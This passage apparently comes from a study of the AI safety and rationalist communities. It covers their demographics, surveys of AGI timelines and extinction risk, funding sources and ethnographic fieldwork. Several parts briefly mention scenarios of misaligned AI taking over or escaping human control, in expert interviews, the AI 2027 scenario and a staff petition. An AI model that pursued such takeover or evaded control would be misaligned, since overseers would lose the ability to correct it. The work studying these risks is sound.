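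Effective altruists are less likely to be male and are further to the left. In their 2020 survey, the median age was 27, 71% were men and 76% were white. In 2019, 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and 86% described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious. More of them chose global poverty than AI as the most important cause that year, so the typical effective altruist was not organising around the singularity.

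These groups have a higher share of men than the general population, but the difference mostly disappears when they are compared with AI researchers. Men made up 81% of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, a higher share than among effective altruists. LessWrong was 89% male, which is higher than the share in the computing profession but closer to it than to the share among effective altruists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts on the dangers of AI, 68% of whom were men. Nearly 80% of the experts who gave a location were in North America or Europe.

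The number of people who work on AI safety is easier to estimate than the number who worry about it. Stephen McAleese, a contributor to LessWrong, added up the staff of known organisations and safety teams and estimated that there were about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical research. The total grew by about 40% a year. His count leaves out many university researchers whose work is relevant. Roytburg and Miller's keyword search found thousands of conference authors, most of whom probably don't see themselves as part of a movement.

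### How far apart the two populations are

In the 2011 LessWrong survey, the median date for the singularity was 2080, up from 2067 in 2009. These figures exclude anyone who thought a singularity too unlikely to date. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 for machines that could do every task. The singularity might come some years after such machines, so the 2061 and 2080 dates are compatible. These surveys don't show that forum readers of that period expected advanced AI sooner than researchers did.

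By 2026 the most committed members expected AGI much sooner. That February, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered questions before a summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

The researchers' figures from 2023 were 2047 and 5%. Part of the 14-year difference in dates must come from the two years of rapid progress between the surveys, and part from the definitions, since AGI usually requires less than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap in risk estimates is harder to explain. The medians differ fivefold, but the means (34% and 16.2%) differ only about twofold, because a minority of mainstream researchers are as worried as anyone at the summit.

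The timing gap may be closing, but the evidence is thin, because both groups have moved their dates earlier and nobody has asked them the same question at regular intervals. There is less sign of convergence on risk. The researchers' median probability for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as their date for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, so people can evidently accept much of the communities' timeline without sharing their fear.

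The researchers and the summit guests are closer to each other than to the general public on whether AGI will happen at all. They mainly disagreed about when, whereas most of the Swedes whom Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed didn't expect it ever to happen. The Swedish figures are also more reliable, because the sample was random and 25.4% of the people invited replied.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers from the field it is discussing. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked attendees a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Community surveys have the same weakness, since the people who fill in a long questionnaire on a forum are probably its keenest users.

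### Laboratory staff and accelerationists

Staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, are among the least surveyed, though their expectations matter most. Only nine of the 272 risk experts worked at such a company, and Field's survey included about 14 people from industry of any kind. The best evidence on these staff comes from interviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

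In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development deliberately, but did not ask it to slow development now.

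A petition can't show what share of employees agree, since some who didn't sign may have feared for their careers and others may never have seen it. But more people signed than McAleese estimated were working on AI safety the year before, so concern about an intelligence explosion now extends well beyond the staff whose job titles mention safety.

Accelerationists are even harder to count. They have no regular census, and many use pseudonyms on social media, where a slogan in a profile may be sincere or a joke. Some of Field's respondents said that people should develop more powerful systems as fast as possible, and they tended to see AI as a controllable tool, but wanting faster progress doesn't make someone an accelerationist.

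## Funding records: who has paid for the communities

The communities' funding is better documented than their membership, because American charities file tax returns, large funders publish their grants, and some donors explain their gifts in public.

### The Singularity Institute's donors

Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky in 2000 and paid for its start. The institute remained tiny for years. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, gives its balance at the end of 2004 as about $32,000.

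Peter Thiel began supporting the institute in the winter of 2005–06 by matching other people's donations up to $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. An outside reviewer had expected many small donors but found that a few large ones supplied most of the revenue.

The institute, now MIRI, publishes donors' lifetime totals in *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026. The largest named donor is Open Philanthropy, with $15.9 million, followed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, with $5.4 million. Jaan Tallinn gave $1.63 million himself, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, gave another $3.4 million. The Thiel Foundation also gave $1.63 million, less than the roughly $2.25 million Thiel invested in DeepMind.

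That list includes only donors who agreed to appear on it. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor before Open Philanthropy. The donors seem to be listed from largest to smallest, so MIRI's largest donor is probably anonymous.

MIRI has had 4,813 contributors. Fewer than 200 of them are listed by name, for giving $5,000 or more. In a 2016 fundraiser, 251 people gave $589,248, an average of about $2,350, but the institute fell $160,000 short of its target. Some of the named donors later became prominent in AI safety. Buck Shlegeris, who gave $72,684, now runs the laboratory Redwood Research, and Victoria Krakovna, who gave $33,104, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and works at Google DeepMind.

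### Singularity University

Singularity University, which bought the institute's name and conference in 2012, gets most of its money from customers. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it to teach people about fast-changing technologies, though people inside and outside the school have said that it is neither a university nor about the singularity. It has charged executives more than $12,000 for a week's course, and it raised $32 million from investors in 2018.

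Its revenue is therefore weak evidence of support for the idea, because a company may send a manager to learn about robotics and gene editing without anyone there expecting an intelligence explosion. These fees mostly paid for corporate training, so counting them would overstate the communities' funding.

### Open Philanthropy becomes the main funder

The field's largest funder grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had turned the Singularity Institute down. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in a post (2010) that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, though he planned to attend that year's Summit and was open to changing his mind. When he interviewed Tallinn for GiveWell (2011), even Tallinn thought the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work.

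Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. Its annual spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI.

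Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million in the field by 2023. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has since grown much faster. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and recruitment of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving attributes the growth partly to its staff's shorter timelines and partly to a wave of new donations it expects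 from elsewhere.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares it with the other main funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
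| Others | $29 million | $50 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1,780 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 56%, but three funders account for 90% of the money expected in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses. The figure for Longview, for example, is double the amount the group moved in the first half of the year.

### Cryptocurrency fortunes

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. Within six months it had made at least $18.7 million in identifiable grants to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million in all. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's payments stopped, and some recipients had to return money they had planned to spend. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

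The FTX fund's $160 million pledge covered all of its causes, including pandemics, so it isn't comparable to the $18.7 million the fund gave to AI safety charities. The genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 contrasts the two figures as if the fund had kept only a ninth of its promise. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, many times what its fund gave to those charities. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to repay creditors.

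The Future of Life Institute received an even larger cryptocurrency gift. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent Buterin an enormous quantity of it without being asked. He gave much of it away, and the institute's share was worth about $665 million on paper. That was more than sixty times what Musk had given the institute in 2015, and enough to fund years of campaigning without another donor.

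### Government and venture money

The 2026 genealogy lists 79 grants and public programmes worth $764 million. Philanthropists provided $415 million, governments $339 million and companies $9 million. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest public entry, at about $159 million. The next largest are $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, and $36.5 million from Canada. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

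That conclusion holds for the itemised list but probably not for the field. The list includes only $177 million of Open Philanthropy's grants, although the funder's annual totals in the same dataset come to $304.5 million. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, more than every government entry combined. Several government entries are also budgets announced for four or five years, while most philanthropic entries are grants.

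Even so, public money has made the field less dependent on one couple. It has also moved some of the work outside the communities, because a government institute answers to ministers and may employ people who have never read LessWrong.

The genealogy counts another $268 million of venture capital separately, because investors expect a return. About two thirds of it went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which sell products that protect companies' AI systems from attacks. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, raised $50 million. Someone can invest in any of these companies without having a view on superintelligence.

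### Why the totals disagree

The largest differences come from what people count as safety, so three different figures for 2024 can all be correct. The genealogy records about $28 million of technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy and notes that the funder has put the figure at about $50 million. Coefficient Giving's total of $168 million also covers security and the recruitment and training of researchers.

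Funding totals can also count the same dollar twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds a group that makes its own grants. The genealogy avoids this for the Future of Life Institute by counting the $39 million the institute has granted to others but not the $665 million it received from Buterin. However, this leaves out what may be the largest gift in the field's history.

Counting pledges as donations also inflates totals. Campos and Schiff write that Musk and other backers donated $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, but that was the amount they pledged. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

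Grant databases leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. The genealogy lists only $1 million of grants for interpretability, although hundreds of papers on it appear every year. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have paid for much of this work themselves.

### Shares in AI companies

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. The pledge was worth $112 billion when the company listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). One per cent of that would roughly match the amount Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

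The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched early staff's share donations three to one and that about half of its employees take part in matching. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds shares worth about $130 billion.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities for global health and animal welfare are also seeking their donations. Anthropic has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its fund and says its own safety research will continue inside the company. A fall in the share price would reduce the value of all these pledges.

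This wealth also creates a conflict of interest, because an organisation that wants to slow AI development may soon depend on donors whose fortunes grow when AI companies do. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, but the money available for grants may still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

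### The money behind faster development

Supporters of faster development rarely need charity, because they can invest. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, raised about $15 billion for new funds in January 2026, part of it for AI companies. Early that year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $650 billion on buildings and equipment by year's end, most of it for AI. The $1.78 billion in the funder bulletin's forecast is less than 0.3% of that amount.

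The comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research, since most of the $650 billion buys chips and data centres, and safety researchers can do useful work with far fewer of them. It is still a fair measure of which activity society is paying for. Most of the investors behind the spending seek profit and do not need to believe in a singularity.

Supporters of faster development have also had more to spend in American politics. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million that year. It wants light national rules in place of state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own committees and by February 2026 was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

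That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The committees opposed to stricter regulation together had $190 million raised or planned, more than nine times Anthropic's gift, though Public First Action also had other donors.

The balance is different for research and policy work. Coefficient Giving committed almost three times as much to AI in 2025 as Leading the Future raised, and some Coefficient grants pay for policy experts. Charitable money cannot go directly into election campaigns, but it can pay to train people who later advise politicians.

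### Did donors manufacture the concern?

Some critics argue that a few rich donors manufactured concern about AI risk. The technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has described the organisations these donors fund as an industrial complex. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices through a fellowship programme.

The records support part of this argument. One couple supplied most of the field's philanthropic money for years, and their advisers chose which research plans, training courses and policy groups could grow. Campos and Schiff, who are sympathetic to the field, write that this funding let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. A politician who hears the same warning from a think tank, a university centre and a congressional adviser may not realise that all three have the same funder.

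Donors have also paid to reach young people. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* describes the Atlas Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund funded. In 2022 it chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants for a summer programme in Berkeley and scholarships of up to $50,000. One participant left convinced that making AI share human goals was a serious problem, and now does research on AI safety. Someone who attended a different programme with the same main funder said its worksheets "indoctrinate you into an ideology", but still went on to work in the field.

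But concern about the dangers of AI predates this funding. Good and Vinge had raised it by 1993, and Yudkowsky became concerned while the Atkinses were paying his institute to speed up AI development. Thiel, the institute's best-known early donor, worried more about delay than about disaster. The institute did not convince Karnofsky in 2010, and he directed large sums to the field only after changing his mind.

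Some of the most influential converts also do not fit the critics' account well. Hinton spent the decade before his warning at Google, which had strong commercial reasons to prefer that he not raise an alarm. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, more than five years before he changed his mind because of ChatGPT.

The AI Impacts surveys offer a rough test of whether funding raised concern among researchers in general. Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety grew about sevenfold between 2016 and 2023, from $6.6 million to $46 million, while researchers' median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction stayed at 5%. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, but any resulting bias would probably have made concern appear to rise. The surveys can't rule out a smaller effect, since the money might have prevented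 a decline in concern or influenced politicians more than scientists.

The collapse of FTX, a major donor, in November 2022 is another test of whether donors were creating the concern about AI, but probably a weak one, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. Public warnings about AI became much more common over the next six months despite the loss of FTX's grants, but the effect of ChatGPT probably swamped the effect of that loss.

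The evidence therefore suggests that donors didn't create the concern about AI risk, but they did decide who could work on it full time, which versions of the problem received attention and how soon politicians heard about them. People worried about discrimination or working conditions had no donor of comparable size. This is a reason to look for independent confirmation of what grant recipients say, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong. The same caution applies to Leading the Future, whose backers have far more money at stake.

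When a funder pays a worried researcher, grant records can't show whether the grant changed the researcher's mind or the funder chose someone who already agreed. They also can't show what would have happened without the money. More records of the same kind would not settle either question. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the development they fear. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety.

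No one can reliably infer a donor's beliefs from a payment either. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, but he also finances work on speed limits and off-switches for AI. He might be hedging or trying to influence the companies from inside, or he might have changed his mind over the years. To learn whether grants change what recipients believe, a researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, and ask both groups about AI risk before the decision and several years later. Public grant databases leave out rejected applicants, so the study would require the funders' cooperation.

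## Fieldwork and interviews: how members live and work with the forecasts

FTX's money prompted the main fieldwork study of the AI safety community. While technology policy researcher Shazeda Ahmed was a doctoral student at Berkeley, she kept meeting people at AI events who were interested in effective altruism and superintelligence. They knew one another well but were outside the mainstream. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she recalled thinking that their influence could grow greatly when FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried began funding their causes in 2022. She and four colleagues published their study, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in 2024.

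Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed then worked, lists the four parts of community life they analysed: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another, and members who work in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas into public debate.

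### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The study begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety research from the forums after work.

Career organisations help people along this path. The best known, 80,000 Hours, ranks the world's problems, gives free advice and lists jobs. On the forums, readers vote on posts, and on LessWrong the votes of users with a strong record count for more. A newcomer can therefore learn the arguments and vocabulary and hear about jobs from the same circle of people. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by a member, warns that many of the people who run clubs and retreats are not experts in AI safety or machine learning. They want recruits,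 so they have less reason to check whether their arguments are sound.

Forecasting gives the other activities a deadline. Members publish reports on when AGI might arrive and enter probabilities on sites such as Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates. A career adviser, for example, can cite an early date when advising someone against a long degree. The forecasts also give members figures they all recognise, even if some disagree with them.

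Some members doubt that this makes forecasts useful for planning. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, another forum post, judges forecasts mainly by whether they directly affect important decisions, such as which causes 80,000 Hours should recommend. Its author saw a gap between crowd forecasts that seem potentially useful and ones that inform such decisions.

Research papers turn a general fear into problems that a newcomer can work on, and the forums circulate these papers quickly. Prizes can attract people the forums haven't reached. In September 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. It published its probabilities, including a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, and offered the largest prizes for work that changed them by a stated amount. Work could also win by informing a panel of "superforecasters",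 people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

FTX collapsed before the December deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and a note on the announcement told entrants that payment was very unlikely and suggested they submit their work to Open Philanthropy's contest instead. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* shows that this contest accepted anything published since 23 September 2022, the day the first one opened, so entrants could reuse their essays. Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries.

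These contests are some of the best evidence that funders treated forecasts as planning tools, since a funder that only wanted to rally supporters would have had little reason to pay people to prove its forecasts wrong. But the funders also chose the questions, and anyone who thought probabilities of AGI were meaningless would have found it hard to win.

### Urgency and belonging

Ahmed thinks the community itself creates much of its urgency. The podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarises her view that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community, and that much of this urgency comes from American fear of China. She has also warned politicians against the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety.

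Her fieldwork supports the first part of this argument better than the second. It can show that the same warnings pass between forums, advisers, researchers and funders, and grow more familiar each time. But people would pass on warnings in much the same way whether or not AGI was near, so watching them can't show that the urgency is false. Ahmed told Hendrix that money spent preventing AI-assisted bioweapons would be wasted if such an attack never happened. That doesn't follow, because the precautions might have prevented it.

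Her observations about belonging are harder to get from other kinds of evidence. People wearing effective altruism merchandise told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Some computer science professors took FTX money to free themselves from teaching and didn't ask what the donor hoped to achieve. On the forums, she and her colleagues saw users suggest not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these movements before becoming a critic, told Hendrix about contacts at DeepMind who reject the movement's vision of the future and simply work on specific problems. A forecast can therefore help create a social circle or an employer that later attracts people who don't believe it.

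The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative about the people they described, or too general. The editors saw this as pressure not to criticise computer scientists. The review process was still weak, because critics of an insular community were relying partly on reviews from a small group that shared their concerns.

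### Three causes compared

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) studied how effective altruists decide what to fund when they can't measure the results. Their paper, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, combines three research projects. The first drew on 55 interviews, conducted between 2013 and 2017, about neglected tropical diseases. The second, between 2010 and 2023, involved 76 interviews and observation among people developing cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. For the third, Taillandier interviewed 46 effective altruists, transhumanists and researchers of existential risk in England and the San Francisco Bay Area between 2016 and 2021. The team added 40 interviews for the comparison, including 15 about AI safety.

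In global health, evidence sometimes led to corrections. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can, for example, lowered its estimate of what deworming achieves after outside reviewers found serious errors in the underlying figures. An advocacy group projected that cultured meat could compete on price in about a decade, but Animal Charity Evaluators thought 10 to 70 years more realistic. It also said the date "meaningfully" affected which ways of helping animals deserved priority, because there is less reason to campaign for better farms if farmed meat will soon disappear.

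AI safety had no trial results and no product to test. Taillandier and colleagues describe how Holden Karnofsky, who had turned MIRI down, changed his mind after reading *Superintelligence* and the 2015 open letter. He had been waiting for established experts to endorse the concern. He then concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that few people had thought about the problem more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. His colleagues doubted that surveys or trends could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI.

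Taillandier and colleagues conclude that funders relied mainly on an investor's intuition that a small chance of an enormous benefit was worth paying for. This slightly understates the role of forecasts, since in 2016 Karnofsky published one that gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. But he used it as a threshold for taking the problem seriously, and doubling the probability would not have changed his decision.

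The interviews suggest that timelines weren't always what persuaded recruits either. A graduate student in computer science had resisted the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of future lives, changed his mind. Its argument for AI safety depends little on short timelines, because if future people matter as much as people alive today, and there could be vastly more of them, even a small and distant risk of extinction can outweigh most present problems.

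Others had practical or moral doubts. A computer science professor said he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but feared losing the grants that supported his students. One donor called the very large expected benefits "magic numbers" and gave most of his donations to a malaria charity. A fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford hoped that concern for the far future was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

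Most of Taillandier's interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, when choosing AI safety could still damage an academic career. The field has since become much larger and better paid, and people joining it now may have different motives.

### Seventeen experts who disagreed

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2024, shows how varied opinion is even among committed members. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked AI safety experts what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. He defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than people.

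Seven experts expected the first general AI to resemble the language models of the time, with improvements, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, pointed out that many people had once expected it to look like AlphaGo, because that was the exciting system then. He thought general AI might differ from language models as much as those models differed from AlphaGo.

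The experts also disagreed about the danger. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions. Four blamed careless companies in their scenarios, but another was more concerned about people misusing freely available models. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that the world could go from fairly normal to having dangerously superhuman AI in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years, which might give a government time to pass a law.

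Filan also questioned how useful exact dates were. He thought AGI could arrive within ten years and would be surprised if it took more than a hundred, but said putting numbers on this wouldn't add much information. The interviewer collected dates anyway and directed readers to forecasts from larger groups, including the Metaculus median of 2031.

These interviews can't show how common any opinion is. Four experts thought progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Reporting that 24% of the experts (4 of 17) expected a sudden takeoff would be wrong, because the other 12 didn't necessarily disagree. Reporting 80% (4 of 5) would also be wrong, because people with strong views are more likely to bring them up. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety and seniority, and everyone he approached already took existential risk somewhat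 seriously. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available.

Naming the experts let readers compare their answers with their published work, but it may have made the experts more careful. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a later interview study, gave researchers pseudonyms and described their employers only in general terms. For the main questions, the AI model Claude read each transcript separately and classified the person's position. People may speak more freely when they are anonymous, but outsiders have less chance of noticing a mistake.

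### Hope and dread among transhumanists

Anthropologists have studied the transhumanist side of these communities for longer. Abou Farman did fieldwork among people who hope to defeat death through technology, including some who arrange to have their bodies frozen. In *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), he explains that cryonics gave the early movement practices as well as an idea. A member could sign up with a company and wait among space enthusiasts, computer scientists and science-fiction writers who shared the hope of being revived.

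The writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, one of the movement's founders, renamed himself FM-2030 after the year in which he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday. From the name, other people could tell what he stood for. He died in 2000, at 69, and the company Alcor froze his body. His followers did not have to give up the idea, because they could still hope for his revival.

Farman also traces a tension back to Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Huxley wanted people to take responsibility for their own future, but he also thought they were helping the universe become conscious of itself. Later transhumanists took this further and imagined people giving way to superior machines. For someone who believes this, a forecast of superintelligence can give life a purpose even if it doesn't help with any decision.

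James MacFarlane spent 24 months observing, interviewing and surveying advocates of technological enhancement for his doctoral thesis, *The Techno-centred Imagination* (2018). He wanted to know why their visions kept inspiring people despite criticism and discouraging evidence. He argues that advocates start from existing science, which lets them feel realistic, and then form much bolder hopes about what it will become. The belief is hard to disprove because it draws on science that already exists to promise results that are still in the future. However, MacFarlane studied enhancement in general, and many of the people he met were more interested in longer lives than in AI.

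The anthropologist Beth Singler paid more attention to fear. For *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), she did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and singularity-focused groups. She found that people felt both hope and despair about the same expected future, and argued that the anxiety deserved study in its own right.

She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and some readers reported distress, although most members seem never to have taken the idea seriously. The basilisk came with no date and hardly any evidence, so a forecast evidently doesn't need to be precise or plausible to affect someone's life. Online fieldwork can find such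 reactions but can't reliably show how common they are, because frightened readers are more likely to post than indifferent ones.

### Savings, degrees and children

Some members have made financial decisions because of their timelines. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't put money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that by the time he could use retirement savings, he expected everything to be automated, if people still existed.

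Giving up saving makes sense only if the risk is very high. AI safety leaders gave a median risk of 25% in February 2026. At that level, money saved for old age would still have at least a 75% chance of being useful, unless AI made everyone rich. Soares is far more pessimistic, so his decision not to save fits his forecast, but it would be a mistake for most people who share the median view.

Students have left university for similar reasons. Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told *Forbes* in 2025 that she had worried that, because of AGI, she might not live to graduate. She left and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research in Berkeley. According to *Forbes*, his brother, roommate and girlfriend also took leave from Harvard to work for OpenAI. People close to one another can therefore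 share the same expectation but choose different work, some in AI safety and others at a company racing to build AGI.

Nikola Jurković, a recent graduate who had helped run Harvard's AI safety club, gave *Forbes* a reason for leaving university that was based on careers rather than extinction. He argued that if AI will automate most careers by the end of the decade, each year at university uses up one of the few working years left.

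It's hard to tell how much the forecasts mattered in these cases. Students often leave good universities for start-ups, and Blair and Kaufman might have wanted the jobs they left for even if they had expected AGI in 2045. They may also be able to return. But someone who moves to Berkeley because of a forecast may find it harder to doubt while living among many people who share it.

People who expect transformative AI soon may still choose to have children. The blogger Scott Alexander became a father of twins a little over a year before he helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. A parent can believe that a child's life will be worth living even if the future is uncertain, or want children enough to have them despite the forecast.

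Journalists look for unusual stories and rarely write about a student who reads the same forecasts, feels worried and still finishes a degree, so these examples can't show how often members change their lives.

### Harmful groups at the edges

A few small groups connected to the rationalist community have harmed their members or other people. In 2021 Zoe Curzi described intense psychological pressure during her time at Leverage Research, a San Francisco organisation with ambitious plans to improve the world. Authorities have linked the Zizians, a group that fell out with rationalist organisations, to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including that of a US Border Patrol agent.

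Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the rationalist community, examined such groups for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025. Brennan pointed to isolation, constant discussion of members' psychology, and the belief that the fate of the world depended on the group. An early date for AGI could make that belief more dangerous, because it seems to justify extreme demands. But most people with short timelines never join such a group. The groups involved a few dozen people at most, while thousands use the forums, and nobody has shown whether people join them at a higher rate than in other intense subcultures.

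### How members respond

Members have made many of the same criticisms as Ahmed. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, experts complained that the community was too insular, relied too much on theory and lacked independent thought. Some thought it had put people off with strange or extreme views, or had helped AGI companies and so encouraged a race. Others regretted that it had neglected policy or called for a pause. The interviewer found no consensus about which mistakes mattered.

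Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, disputes the charge of insularity. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024), he points out that people who worry about AI come from many countries and professions, and that some of them build AI for a living. However, much of this variety comes from how broadly he defines the community. He even cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has ridiculed believers in the singularity, as someone who shares the concern. The disagreements among the FAR AI interviewees are better evidence against insularity, since all of them clearly belong to the community. Still, people can disagree about how AI would cause a disaster while sharing an unexamined assumption that it might.

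Another response is to make the community's work easier for outsiders to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts Ahmed and colleagues' concern that a close network built on trust could become a monoculture. It proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. This would help outsiders check experiments, which they can repeat. A timeline based on judgement is harder to check, because outsiders who read the published reasoning must still decide whether to trust the forecaster.

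## Studies of texts: religious, political and corporate readings of the forecasts

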